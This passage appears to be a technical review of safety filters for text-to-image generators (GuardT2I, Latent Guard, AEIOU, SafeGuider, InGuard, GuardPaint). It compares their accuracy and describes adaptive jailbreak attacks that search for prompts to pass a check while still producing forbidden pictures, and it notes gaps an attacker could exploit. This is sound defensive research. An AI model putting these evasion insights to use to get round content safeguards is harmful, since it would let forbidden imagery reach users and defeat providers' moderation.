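Yang and colleagues counted a picture as forbidden if it triggered Stable Diffusion's own image checker, which flagged far fewer pictures than a nudity detector did in *From Seed to Harvest*. If the checker missed as much here, the attack's real success rate would be much higher. The added objective also covered only the similarity test, so the search never tried to keep listed words out of the recovered text. An attack that targeted both the similarity test and the word list might do better.

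Yang and colleagues add that the prompts that got past GuardT2I tended to produce poor pictures, and so are less of a threat. They show sample pictures but no measurements of quality. The observation fits their argument, since an embedding pulled toward two goals should guide the generator less well. But a poor picture of a forbidden subject can still break the rules.

Even with these reservations, the result compares well with many others. Yang and colleagues cite a success rate of more than 85% for MMA-Diffusion against Stable Diffusion's image checker. In their main test of GuardT2I, the attack's published prompts, written without knowledge of the defence, succeeded 10.2% of the time. Knowing about the defence raised that to between 16% and 24%. Most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues tested did far worse, but they faced more varied attackers, including people, while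 nobody in Yang and colleagues' test wrote prompts against GuardT2I by hand.

### The original scores and a rival's rerun

In their main test, Yang and colleagues measured how well GuardT2I separates attack prompts from harmless ones. They used four sets of prompts made by attack programs and one set, I2P, written by people. I2P contains about 4,700 prompts from online communities, and the researchers also scored its sexual prompts as a separate set. GuardT2I's AUROC averaged 96.77 out of a perfect 100, ranging from 92.56 on the full I2P set to 99.91 on Ring-A-Bell.

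Much of GuardT2I's average lead over OpenAI's moderation service comes from the MMA-Diffusion prompts, on which it scored 98.86 to OpenAI's 73.02. Without that set, GuardT2I would average 96.3 and OpenAI's service 94.0. Yang and colleagues reported no error bars and used one fixed random seed, so a lead of 2 points is not secure. OpenAI's service scored slightly higher than GuardT2I on SneakyPrompt's prompts, 98.50 to 97.86, and almost as high on Ring-A-Bell's and on the sexual prompts. It is also a general text filter with no access to the embedding.

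GuardT2I also blocks more harmless prompts than its AUROC would lead one to expect. To catch 95% of the attack prompts, it had to block 19% of harmless ones on average. The figure was 0.35% for Ring-A-Bell but 35% for I2P and 42% for prompts from Prompting4Debugging. Yang and colleagues still describe the effect on normal use as small. At a more practical threshold, which blocked 5% of harmless prompts, attacks aimed at sexual pictures succeeded 11.7% of the time on average. I2P's sexual prompts, which people wrote without any attack program, succeeded most often, at 26.4%.

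Wang and colleagues later compared GuardT2I with AEIOU, their own detector, which works inside the text encoder. They used a different test, and their results for GuardT2I were noticeably worse.

| Measure | Original test | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.968 | 0.916 |
| Harmless prompts blocked to catch 95% of attacks | 19% | Not reported |
| Detection at 7.8% false positives | Not reported | 71% |
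| Detection at 1% false positives | Not reported | 35% |

For a company, the last two rows matter most. At 71% detection and 7.8% false positives, GuardT2I would block about 7,100 of the 10,000 harmful prompts in the earlier example of a million prompts, along with about 77,000 harmless ones. With a threshold that blocks only 1% of harmless prompts, it would block about 9,900 harmless prompts but let 6,500 harmful ones through. In the same rerun, OpenAI's moderation service caught 50% of harmful prompts at 1% false positives, although its AUROC was lower, at 0.862. A company that can accept blocking only 1% of harmless prompts would therefore do better with OpenAI's service, even though GuardT2I has the higher AUROC.

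Part of the gap between the two tests comes from the mix of harmful prompts. The original average counts every set equally, regardless of size. Wang and colleagues pooled their prompts, and nearly half of the harmful ones came from I2P. GuardT2I caught only about 60% of the I2P prompts, compared with 80% to 100% on each set made by attack programs.

The mix of prompts can't explain the whole drop, though. As long as the harmless prompts stay the same, the AUROC on a pool of harmful prompts is the average of the AUROCs on its parts, weighted by their size. If half of the pool had scored 0.926, as I2P did in the original test, and the other half 0.987, as the four attack programs did on average, the whole pool would have scored about 0.957, but the rerun's score was 0.916. The pool included some sets that were not in the original test, such as discriminatory posts from the forum 4chan, but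 GuardT2I also did worse on prompts that appear in both tests. On MMA-Diffusion's published prompts, it detected 95% at a false positive rate of 6.6% in the original test, and 84% at 7.8% in the rerun.

Something other than the harmful prompts must therefore differ, and the harmless prompts are an obvious candidate. Wang and colleagues used 25,008 captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, after removing any that contained sensitive words. Yang and colleagues don't name the source of their harmless prompts. If Yang and colleagues' prompts resembled the captions the translator was trained on, it would have reproduced them unusually well, making them easier to tell apart from attacks. The two teams may also have run the software differently. The rerun took 352 milliseconds per prompt, about six times as long as Yang and colleagues reported, although both teams name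 the same type of GPU.

Both teams had an interest in their own system doing well. Wang and colleagues had more reason to tune AEIOU than a competitor's detector. They also trained it on 2,000 prompts from the same pool as the test, while GuardT2I saw none of them, so AEIOU's near-perfect score of 0.999 is weak evidence of how far ahead it would be on unfamiliar prompts. Yang and colleagues also chose their own tests, and GuardT2I did best against OpenAI's service on an attack from their own group. The rerun is the safer guide for planning, because its harmless set is large and known and it reports detection at a low false positive rate. A company considering GuardT2I should still repeat the measurement on its own users' prompts.

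### Prompts that the encoder reads correctly

This check can reveal an attack only if the prompt's words and its embedding disagree. The similarity score will be high, whatever the picture shows, if a user writes a fluent prompt, the encoder captures its meaning and the translator recovers it. The visual stand-ins that OpenAI's testers tried on early versions of DALL·E 3 can get past the check this way, because the harm appears only in the picture.

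Two of the failures that Yang and colleagues published are like this. A prompt for a fake news photograph of Donald Trump in jail scored 0.74, and one that put the comic-book villain Thanos into a video game scored 0.92. I2P lists both as harmful, although few companies would prohibit the second. Two harmless prompts scored lower, at 0.63 and 0.69, and GuardT2I blocked them. One asked for the cover of a book on criminological theory and the other for a picture containing words connected with Malayalam, an Indian language. The translator had garbled the unusual terms. Because the harmless prompts scored below the harmful ones, no threshold can classify all four correctly, and a stricter one would block more harmless prompts.

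The researchers suggest adding "Donald Trump" to the word list, which would block the fake photograph but also every innocent picture of him. They regard the false alarms as less serious because Stable Diffusion draws rare terms badly anyway. This argument is weaker now that newer generators draw text and unusual subjects much better. The false alarms would also mainly affect people who use specialised or non-English vocabulary, and a company that reported only an average false positive rate might not notice.

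The similarity test on its own nevertheless reached an AUROC of 0.92 on I2P, whose prompts were mostly written for a generator rather than to get past a filter. The word list reached 0.52. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for the test's success on these human-written prompts. It measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. I2P averaged 2,587, compared with 86 for the paper's own prompts after a language model had polished them. People who write for image generators often string together artists' names, camera terms and fragments, and a translator trained on captions may fail to reproduce these whether or not they are harmful.

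I2P's prompts are also less harmful than its label suggests. Only 32% of the images Zhang and colleagues generated from them were risky. A check that flags most of these prompts may be partly detecting their unusual style. If so, it would raise more false alarms on enthusiasts' long, fragmentary prompts than on the caption-like prompts in Wang and colleagues' harmless set, and it would miss more harmful prompts written in good English. A company can test for both problems by running the check on ordinary prompts from its heaviest users and on a set of fluent harmful prompts.

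Fluent harmful prompts are easy to find. Zhang and colleagues collected 6,432 of them in 14 categories, keeping only those that produced the intended risky content on at least one of two current generators. In their comparison, 74% of the pictures generated from these prompts were risky, compared with 32% for I2P. Better generators were also more likely to produce risky pictures. Given two tries at each prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a risky picture for 79% of the prompts and Stable Diffusion 3 for 92%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better models follow instructions more closely, so they can draw complicated scenes such as a theft, where the harm depends on how the people and objects relate. Attackers have less need for gibberish prompts if a clear sentence produces the forbidden picture. Yang and colleagues tested GuardT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model for which obscure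 prompts were the main concern.

The simplest improvement is to replace the word list with a full prompt filter and run it on both the user's prompt and the recovered text. The filter could then recognise violent or political descriptions that contain no listed word. Yang and colleagues suggest running GuardT2I alongside an existing moderation tool. Neither change would catch harm that appears only in the picture. *InGuard* (2026) checks both the prompt and the half-finished picture. It blocks the worst prompts, steers risky ones towards a safe picture and lets the rest through, checking the pictures from this last group while the generator is still removing noise. In the paper's own tests on five current open models, between 97.9% and 98.8% of outcomes were safe.

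## Placing the filter inside the text encoder

GuardT2I accepted "a coastal beacon in the evening" in the earlier example because the recovered text matched the prompt. A filter that classifies the embedding doesn't depend on a mismatch between the prompt and the recovered text. The beacon and lighthouse prompts have similar embeddings, so the filter can treat them alike even though they share no important word. It can also catch a meaningless string, because the string can affect the picture only through the embedding. The generator computes the embedding anyway, so the check adds little computation.

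### A blocklist of meanings

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the idea of a blocklist but compares meanings instead of spellings. A small network added to the CLIP encoder places prompts and forbidden concepts in one shared space, and the system blocks a prompt if its cosine similarity to any listed concept is too high. A company can add a concept, such as the name of a newly elected president, without retraining.

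To train the network, the researchers had a language model write prompts around 578 forbidden concepts, then rewrite each prompt without the concept. For example, "A man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". Training pulled each harmful prompt towards its concept and pushed the harmless version away, so the network had to learn which part of the sentence mattered. Without the harmless versions, the AUROC on prompts that used a synonym for the forbidden concept fell from 0.914 to 0.607.

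On new prompts like those it was trained on, Latent Guard reached an AUROC of 0.985, and 0.944 on 145 concepts absent from its training data. It did much worse on prompts from other sources, with Liu and colleagues measuring 0.749 on a mixture of I2P and harmless captions. Two teams with competing detectors later got similar results. Wang and colleagues measured 0.758 on their own pool of prompts, and *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) reports an average of 0.69. The higher scores are probably largely due to the test prompts coming from the same language model as the training prompts.

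Latent Guard also depends on a thorough list of concepts. When the researchers removed half of them, its accuracy on a public set of harmful and harmless prompts fell from 79% to 60%.

### Why AEIOU reads the attention heads

Wang and colleagues argue that the final embedding is a poor place to detect harmful prompts. The CLIP text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. An attention head gathers information from different positions in the prompt, giving some more weight than others. Each layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to its input from the previous layer. If one head responds strongly to a forbidden word while the other 11 respond to harmless details such as a beach, the light and the painting style, the combined output may mostly reflect the harmless details.

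The researchers plotted the outputs of individual heads and found that some separated harmful prompts from harmless ones much better than the final embedding did. Different heads were sensitive to different subjects. One head separated violent and hateful prompts, but not sexual ones, from harmless prompts. Another separated sexual and hateful prompts, but not violent ones.

AEIOU therefore records each head's output before the layer combines them. In CLIP, each position contains information only about the text up to that point, so AEIOU uses the marker at the end of the prompt, which covers everything. The output of one head at that marker is

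c = Σ αᵢ W zᵢ, summed over all positions i in the prompt

Here zᵢ is the list of numbers the head receives for position i, αᵢ is the weight it gives that position, and W is a matrix the encoder learned for this head during its original training. AEIOU leaves all of these unchanged.

### Finding one direction per head

The developers next run a set of harmful and harmless prompts through the encoder. For each head, they look for a direction along which the two groups lie far apart while the prompts within each group stay close together. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, gives this direction as

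u = S⁻¹ (μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

The two μ terms are the average outputs for the harmful and harmless prompts. S is a matrix that measures how much the outputs vary within the groups:

S = Σ (c − μ)(c − μ)ᵀ, summed over all prompts, with μ the average of the prompt's own group

Multiplying by the inverse of S gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to harm. Wang and colleagues write S as a sum of squared lengths, but that would be a single number, and multiplying by its inverse would not change the direction between the averages. They presumably mean the standard matrix given here.

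An example with invented values shows why S matters. Suppose a company forbids lighthouses and a head's output has only two numbers.

| Prompts | Head outputs | Scores along the line between the averages | Scores along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (−2, 0), (2, 0), (0, −1), (0, 1) | −1.9, 1.9, −0.3, 0.3 | −1.2, 1.2, −0.8, 0.8 |
| Forbidden | (1, 1), (5, 1), (3, 0), (3, 2) | 1.3, 5.1, 2.8, 3.5 | 1.4, 3.8, 1.8, 3.4 |

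The averages are (0, 0) and (3, 1), so they differ by (3, 1). Within the groups, the squared deviations add up to 16 for the first number and 4 for the second, and the cross terms cancel out. Multiplying by S⁻¹ therefore divides the first number by 16 and the second by 4, which gives u = (3/16, 1/4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. The averages differ more in the first number, but u gives more weight to the second because it varies less within the groups. Along the line between the averages, one harmless prompt scores 1.9 and one forbidden prompt only 1.3, so no threshold can separate the groups. Along u, a threshold of 1.3 separates them completely.

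The score of a new prompt at one head is its projection onto that head's direction:

head score = (c · u) / |u|

An output of (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. AEIOU averages the scores of all 144 heads in this encoder and blocks the prompt if the average is above a threshold. If there were only three heads, with scores of 2.0, 0.3 and 1.9, the average would be 1.4, and AEIOU would block the prompt at a threshold of 1.3.

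Wang and colleagues say the threshold should in theory be zero, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, and it isn't zero in the example. In practice, they choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score on the training prompts. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of blocked prompts that are harmful.

The average gives no extra weight to the heads that separate the groups best, so a prompt that scores as harmful in only a few heads could get a low overall score. A variant of AEIOU finds separate directions for seven kinds of harm and uses the highest of the seven scores. It raised detection of prompts about illegal activity from 93.4% to 97.3% but did slightly worse on hate and harassment, which the researchers suspect overlap with other categories.

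### Results on fixed prompts

Wang and colleagues trained AEIOU on 2,000 prompts drawn at random from their pool of about 35,000, and tested it on the rest. They fitted it to three text encoders: the usual CLIP, a larger CLIP, and T5, a language model that several newer generators use.

| Detector | Detection | False positives | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEIOU, usual CLIP | 98.3% | 0.85% | 0.64 ms |
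| AEIOU, larger CLIP | 97.5% | 0.82% | 1.84 ms |
| AEIOU, T5 | 97.3% | 1.02% | 6.71 ms |
| Latent Guard | 50.2% | 14.0% | 167.9 ms |

The difference in speed is less certain than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues measured about 1 ms for Latent Guard with 578 concepts, but they timed only the network they added. Both detectors take very little time compared with generating an image.

AEIOU also detects attacks it was not trained on. The researchers trained one version on only harmless and openly harmful prompts, with no attack prompts, and it still caught at least 98% of the prompts from each of five attack programs.

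Trained on only ten prompts, half of them harmful, AEIOU detected 91.7% of harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 2.8%. The two groups must therefore be easy to tell apart. The difference could be harm, but it could also be writing style, because the harmless prompts were all plain photo captions, while many of the harmful ones came from I2P and had its fragmentary style.

Style can't explain all of AEIOU's results, so its directions must capture a good deal of real harm. The harmful prompts included 1,143 mostly sexual captions from LAION-COCO, and AEIOU caught 99.8% of those it was tested on, even though they were captions too. The researchers also used AEIOU's scores to find the most harmful words in 100 prompts. Removing those words reduced the number of forbidden pictures from 87 to 5.

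AEIOU's results on I2P are harder to interpret. It flagged 96.5% of the prompts the researchers had classed as mildly harmful and 98.6% of the more harmful ones. But most of the pictures Zhang and colleagues generated from I2P were not risky. Some of the prompts may have described something harmful that the generators failed to draw, and AEIOU may have flagged others for their style.

The detection rate is therefore easier to trust than the false positive rate. The test contained no harmless prompts written by regular users of image generators, and the researchers had removed captions with sensitive words, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. In the earlier example of a million prompts, the filter would block about 8,400 harmless prompts at a false positive rate of 0.85%, but 49,500 if the rate on real prompts were 5%. The training and test prompts also came from the same sources,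 so a detector that had only learned to recognise captions would do just as well on the test.

### Later detectors and harder harmless prompts

*InGuard* tests false alarms better, because its harmless prompts include borderline cases, such as descriptions of characters that resemble a protected cartoon character. Its prompt classifier averages the encoder's output over all the words and passes the result to a small neural network. Across five current generators, the classifier wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, four to eight times AEIOU's rate with the usual CLIP. The two tests cover different kinds of content, and a flag in InGuard may lead to an adjusted picture instead of a refusal. Still, the higher rates suggest that plain captions are too easy a test.

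*InGuard* also compared its classifier with two text classifiers that don't use the generator's encoder. These wrongly flagged 8.0% and 13.1% of harmless prompts and were 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate at grading sexual content. Reading the encoder seems to help, but the improvement may come from the encoder's size rather than its role in guiding the picture. These generators use language models with billions of parameters as text encoders, while the larger of the two separate classifiers has 282 million.

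SafeGuider challenges AEIOU's reason for looking inside the encoder. Qi and colleagues trained a three-layer neural network on only the final embedding at the end-of-text marker, which Wang and colleagues consider too mixed to separate reliably. On attack sets it had not seen in training, SafeGuider let through at most 5.5% of prompts. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of captions from one collection and 0.15% from another.

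The two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues showed the overlap on a two-dimensional map, but the embedding has 768 dimensions, and groups that overlap on a map can still be separable in the full space. Some evidence supports AEIOU's approach. In tests using the heads of one layer at a time, the middle layers of both CLIP encoders did better than the final ones, although in T5 the later layers did best. Latent Guard's poor result can't settle whether the heads work better than the final embedding, because its training data were different. A fair comparison would train one detector on the heads and another on the final embedding, using the same prompts.

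Qi and colleagues included harmless captions with sensitive words, such as one about bridesmaids' dresses in nude tones, which makes their harmless examples somewhat harder to classify than AEIOU's. But both of their harmless sets consist of captions, so the same doubt applies to SafeGuider's low false positive rates.

Comparisons between detectors depend heavily on how each team sets up the others' software. GuardT2I blocked about 48% of harmless MSCOCO captions in Qi and colleagues' test, but only 7.8% in Wang and colleagues' rerun.

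When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it removes words until the embedding looks safe while staying reasonably close to the original. This adds an average of about 12 seconds per picture on hardware that takes 65 seconds to draw one. It also protects less than refusing the prompt, so a company that wants the strongest protection should refuse. The detector flagged 94.5% of I2P's sexual prompts, but modifying the prompts removed only 83% of the nudity that NudeNet had found in the original pictures.

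Other studies find a similar signal elsewhere in the pipeline. *Keep It CALM* (2026) removed a single "unsafe" direction from prompt embeddings and found that this changed harmful prompts more than harmless ones in all three encoders it tested. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) uses CLIP's output to score a prompt by its distance from known harmful and harmless examples. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a simple detector that reads the generator's internal values during the first steps of image generation and needs no attack prompts for training.

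All of these methods need access to the model. A company that runs its own generator can read the encoder's output, but one that buys pictures from another provider usually can't. Recalculating AEIOU's directions for a new encoder takes little compute. For generators whose encoder can't be accessed, Qi and colleagues suggest running a separate copy of CLIP in front. But the filter would then check a different representation from the one that guides the picture, which brings back the mismatch this approach was meant to remove.

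### Attacks that target SafeGuider

Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider against an attacker with full knowledge of the generator and the detector. Like Yang and colleagues, they adapted MMA-Diffusion by adding a second objective, to pass the check. They started from Prompting4Debugging prompts, 87.2% of which produced forbidden pictures on the unprotected generator.

Without adaptation, 0.46% of the prompts succeeded against SafeGuider. The best adaptive attack, which weighted both objectives equally, succeeded 1.84% of the time. The published percentages fit a set of 218 prompts, so 1.84% would be four successes. A trick with special tokens, borrowed from attacks on chatbots, made no difference.

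Qi and colleagues explain the low rate by the conflict that also protects GuardT2I, between passing the check and getting the forbidden picture. But one result suggests that the attack itself was weak. When the researchers set the search only to pass the check, just 7.3% of its prompts passed, even though any harmless prompt would do and SafeGuider accepts more than 99% of harmless captions. The adapted attack on GuardT2I got 71% of its prompts past the check while still giving some weight to the picture. Because the search against SafeGuider rarely succeeded even when it could abandon the forbidden picture, the low rate is little evidence of how hard SafeGuider is to beat.

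AEIOU caught 99.1% of fixed Prompting4Debugging prompts, and SafeGuider caught 99.5%. But Wang and colleagues' adaptive attack on AEIOU, also based on MMA-Diffusion, succeeded for 28 of 100 targets, as judged by people. The two adaptive tests used different prompts and different ways of judging the pictures, so they don't show that SafeGuider is the stronger defence. Until someone runs the same attack on both, a defender should not rely on SafeGuider's 1.84%.

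## Checking the picture against the request

A filter that reads only the prompt or its embedding can't stop a forbidden picture that comes from a harmless prompt. *InGuard* tested five current generators on several groups of harmless prompts, then used a vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text, to look for risky content in the results. At worst, the model flagged 3.2% of the pictures from one group. Some of those flags were probably mistakes, and some of the prompts were deliberately close to a forbidden subject, so the rate for ordinary prompts is probably lower.

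### Three kinds of check

The simplest check classifies the picture without looking at the prompt, as Stable Diffusion's image checker does.

A description check has a captioning model describe the picture, then measures how similar the description is to the prompt. GuardT2I makes the same comparison with text recovered from the embedding, but a description of the picture can also reveal things the generator added that weren't in the prompt. CLIP can compare the picture and the prompt directly. Both the description check and CLIP can miss small details.

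A joint check gives the picture, the prompt and the company's rules to a vision-language model and asks whether the picture breaks the rules.

Suppose again that a company forbids pictures of lighthouses, and this time also forbids the written word. If each model does its job well, the checks should give these results:

| Prompt | What the picture shows | Picture alone | Description check | Joint check |
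|---|---|---|---|---|
| a rocky coast at dusk | a coast with a lighthouse | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| a rocky coast at dusk | a coast with a fishing boat | Accepted | Blocked by mistake | Accepted |
| a white water tower by the sea | a white water tower | Blocked by mistake | Accepted | Accepted |
| a coastal beacon in the evening | a lighthouse | Blocked | Accepted by mistake | Blocked |
| a travel poster | a poster that reads "Visit the lighthouse" | Accepted by mistake | Accepted by mistake | Blocked if the model reads the words |

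In the first row, the prompt is harmless, but the generator added a lighthouse. The classifier blocks the picture because it detects a lighthouse. The description check blocks it because the prompt doesn't mention one, so it could also catch a forbidden subject that no classifier has been trained to detect. But nearly all pictures contain things the prompt leaves out, such as the fishing boat, so a strict comparison would block many of them.

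The description is more useful as input to the prompt filter. The filter would ignore the fishing boat but block the lighthouse, even if the user had called it a beacon.

The water tower looks like a lighthouse, but the prompt makes clear what it is. The lookalike cartoon characters in *InGuard* are a real example. However, an attacker writes their own prompt and could call a lighthouse a water tower, so a joint check should not be able to overrule a classifier that is confident about the picture.

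### Forbidden words in the picture

The poster in the last row gets past a classifier trained to recognise lighthouses because it doesn't show one. A captioning model may describe it only as a poster with white lettering. To catch it, the system has to read the words. Optical character recognition can convert them into text, which the system can then send through its ordinary prompt filter. Reading the words matters more now that newer generators can draw whole sentences legibly.

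If the user specified the wording, the system can also compare the words it reads in the image with the words requested. A mismatch is weak evidence of a problem, because generators still misspell words and text recognition makes mistakes with handwriting and decorative lettering. Matching words still have to go through the filter, because the user may have asked for something forbidden.

A harmless sentence and a harmless photograph can make a hateful poster when combined, so checking the words separately from the picture isn't always enough. The joint check should receive the recognised text along with the picture. A company should separately test how well the checker reads text, using pictures in which only the words break the rules, because a checker that can't read text could still have a high overall accuracy score.

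### A matching picture can still be forbidden

Any comparison between picture and prompt has the same main limit as GuardT2I. The beacon prompt passes because everything matches, even though the picture is forbidden. The comparison can reveal a problem when the two differ, but a match only shows that the generator followed the prompt.

When testing an attack, Jin and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if, among other conditions, the picture matches the forbidden request as it stood before the attack program disguised it. A company defending its generator can't make that comparison because it receives only the disguised prompt, which may describe the picture accurately.

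Comparisons may also become less useful as generators follow prompts more closely and produce fewer mismatches. A defender can look harder when it finds a mismatch, but should never let a match cancel a warning from another check.

### Accuracy, speed and cost

Jin and colleagues compared image checkers on human-labelled pictures from ten generators, 6,000 of them harmless and 5,439 forbidden. The checkers took only the pictures as input.

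| Checker | Forbidden pictures caught | Harmless pictures blocked | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.0% | 0.30% | Not reported |
| Azure's moderation service | 21.4% | 0.12% | Not reported |
| Q16, a small classifier | 41.0% | 6.4% | 0.14 s |
| Multihead Detector, a small classifier | 53.5% | 4.2% | 0.20 s |
| LlavaGuard, a vision-language model | 44.9% | 4.1% | 12.6 s |
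| GPT-4o, a vision-language model | 86.4% | 2.9% | Not reported |

GPT-4o did far better than the rest, but LlavaGuard did worse than a small classifier that was about 60 times faster. Evidently, a model that can read both pictures and text isn't necessarily a good checker. Even GPT-4o would block about 28,700 harmless pictures if its false positive rate held for the 990,000 harmless requests in the earlier example. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to test them on its own pictures.

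In Jin and colleagues' test, OpenAI's moderation service had an AUROC of 0.504, about the same as guessing, although it was the most accurate of the three judges in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. The subjects may explain part of the gap, since Jin and colleagues' forbidden pictures came from prompts that also covered disinformation and copyright, which the service rarely caught in prompts either. A company choosing a checker should therefore look for results on the subjects it forbids.

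A smaller vision-language model trained for this task can be both fast and accurate. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.0% and 91.3% accuracy on two of its own collections, ahead of GPT-4o on both. A company using the model writes its rules into the instructions, so it can add a forbidden subject without retraining. The 91.3% is the more useful result, because people labelled that collection and about three-quarters of its 2,863 pictures came from image generators. The other collection kept harmful pictures only if four vision-language models agreed on the category, which leaves out the hard cases. One of those four was also a base model for SafeVision.

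The SafeVision paper reports a speed of about 300 milliseconds per picture in the text and under 100 in a figure, and describes SafeVision as more than 16 times faster than GPT-4o. If SafeVision takes 300 milliseconds, GPT-4o would need about 5 seconds. The delay matters because OpenAI's fastest setting takes about 6 seconds to draw a picture. A LlavaGuard check would roughly triple the user's wait.

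Slower checkers also use more GPU time. If a GPU handles one picture at a time, checking a million pictures takes about 55 GPU-hours with the Multihead Detector, 83 with SafeVision and 3,500 with LlavaGuard. Processing pictures in batches would lower all three figures. A company could also run a fast classifier on every picture and use a slower, better model only for uncertain cases, but any forbidden picture that the classifier confidently accepted would never reach that model.

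Asking a checker to explain its verdicts slows it down and may not make them more accurate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that writes out its reasoning with one that returns only a label. The label-only guard was more accurate overall and responded about 150 times faster. Both guards judged the replies of vision-language models, not generated pictures, so a company would have to repeat the comparison for an image generator.

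### Testing whether a joint checker uses both inputs

A model that accepts a picture and a prompt may still base its verdict almost entirely on one of them. In the same study, the reasoning guard put only about 6% of its attention on the picture, when an even spread would have put 47% there. The paper notes that low attention doesn't prove that the guard ignored the picture. The label-only guard also did worse on pictures, with its precision falling from 81.7% on text to 67.7%.

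Several public models accept both inputs. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists Meta's Llama Guard 4, which can judge text mixed with pictures, and GuardReasoner-VL, which its developers trained on 123,000 examples containing text, pictures or both. A model that accepts both inputs may still not combine them properly.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) offers a way to test whether a checker uses both the picture and the request. It pairs each picture with one harmless and one harmful request. A checker that uses only the picture must give the same verdict for both requests, so it can't get more than 50% right. But a checker that uses only the request could get every case right, because the request alone determines the answer. The paper therefore adds a test that combines scenes and actions in four ways, so that the checker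 needs the picture as well.

That study concerns chat models that receive pictures from users, but a defender can adapt its design. The test set should pair the same picture with prompts that change the correct verdict, and the same prompt with permitted and forbidden pictures. If accuracy barely changes when the tester removes the picture, the check is relying mostly on the prompt, and a prompt filter could do the same job faster.

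### Repainting the picture as it forms

A check during drawing can save computation. *InGuard* removes in one step all the noise the network predicts in a half-finished picture, which gives a rough preview of the result for a classifier to inspect. *InGuard* saved between 50% and 55.6% of the drawing steps on the requests it stopped.

In *GuardPaint*, Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) try to repair an unsafe picture instead of blocking it. GuardPaint checks the partly drawn picture near the end of the process, because it usually becomes recognisable only after 70% to 80% of the steps. At each chosen step, a neural network called the auditor classifies the picture as safe, nude or violent and maps the areas responsible. If it finds nothing unsafe, drawing continues as usual.

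If the auditor finds a problem, GuardPaint selects the 15% of the picture with the highest risk scores. A second model draws five replacements for that area, and the auditor scores each one:

u = max(0, S − S₀ − 0.01) × B if P ≥ τ_P and F ≥ τ_F, and otherwise u = 0

S is the safety score of the repaired picture and S₀ that of the original. P measures visual quality and F measures how well the picture still matches the prompt, and each must reach its threshold τ. The paper defines B, a score between 0 and 1, in one place as confidence that the harm is gone and in another as how well the edges of the repair blend in.

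Here is an example with invented values, in which S₀ is 0.20 and the thresholds are 0.6 for quality and 0.5 for the match:

| Repair of a forbidden lighthouse | S | P | F | B | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with empty sky | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Replace it with a tree | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Make it fainter | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

GuardPaint would choose the tree. The empty sky is safer but fails because it no longer matches the prompt. Requiring a match is a problem when the prompt asks for something forbidden, since a good repair should not match it. Dhoot and colleagues recognise this and relax the threshold slightly in the last steps.

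If no replacement scores above zero, GuardPaint continues with the unedited picture, so it can release a picture that its auditor flagged. In a small test with ten attack prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GuardPaint accepted a repair in only 56% to 65% of its attempts. A company using GuardPaint should block the picture when the repair fails.

Dhoot and colleagues report these attack success rates:

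| Generator | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| SDXL | MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |
| FLUX.1-dev | MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% |

The improvement is large on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, and mostly smaller on the others. On SDXL, about three-quarters of the original rate remains, although the paper describes the result as a reduction to near zero.

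The comparison is also less direct than it appears in the table. Dhoot and colleagues copied the "before" rates from Jin and colleagues instead of measuring them again. They label these rates as results for the undefended model, but Jin and colleagues had a prompt filter and an image checker switched on. The original benchmark also gives 5.00% for MMA-Diffusion on SDXL, and the 5.25% is for a different generator.

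The "after" rates seem to come from a different number of pictures, because Jin and colleagues used 400 prompts and 1.94% of 400 is 7.76, which isn't a whole number. Part of the drop could therefore come from a change in the test. The drop is also surprisingly large, because the auditor recognises only nudity and violence, while the prompts also cover hate, disinformation, illegal activity and harassment. It would make sense if most of the successful attacks had produced sexual or violent pictures, but the paper gives no breakdown by subject.

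FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching, in which the network learns a nearly straight path from noise to picture. When an attack succeeds on these models despite GuardPaint, the generator often partly draws over the repair in the remaining steps, leaving a blurred or incoherent area. Repairs are also slow. On one A6000 GPU, each step that needed a repair took 7 to 8 seconds on the older models and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1. Harmless requests avoid most of this delay unless the auditor flags them by mistake.

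Nobody has tested GuardPaint against an adaptive attacker. None of the five attacks in the study was designed to evade it, and Dhoot and colleagues name an attack on the auditor as an open threat. An attacker has to fool only the auditor, because the repainting model runs only when the auditor finds something, although the researchers suggest that the attacker would have to fool both. Even without such an attack, the auditor missed 22% of nude pictures and 11% of violent ones in its own test, from which the researchers had removed borderline cases.

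### Hiding the refusal from an attacker

*Disciplined Diffusion* proposes returning an edited picture instead of a refusal, because refusals give attackers useful feedback. With an edited picture, the attacker can't clearly tell whether the system allowed or blocked the request.

If the prompt's embedding looks too much like known harmful examples, the system flags the prompt, draws the picture without showing it to the user and looks for the harmful part. It divides the compressed picture into squares, adds noise to one square at a time, and uses CLIP to measure how much the picture's similarity to the harmful examples falls:

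sensitivity of a square = max(0, similarity before − similarity after)

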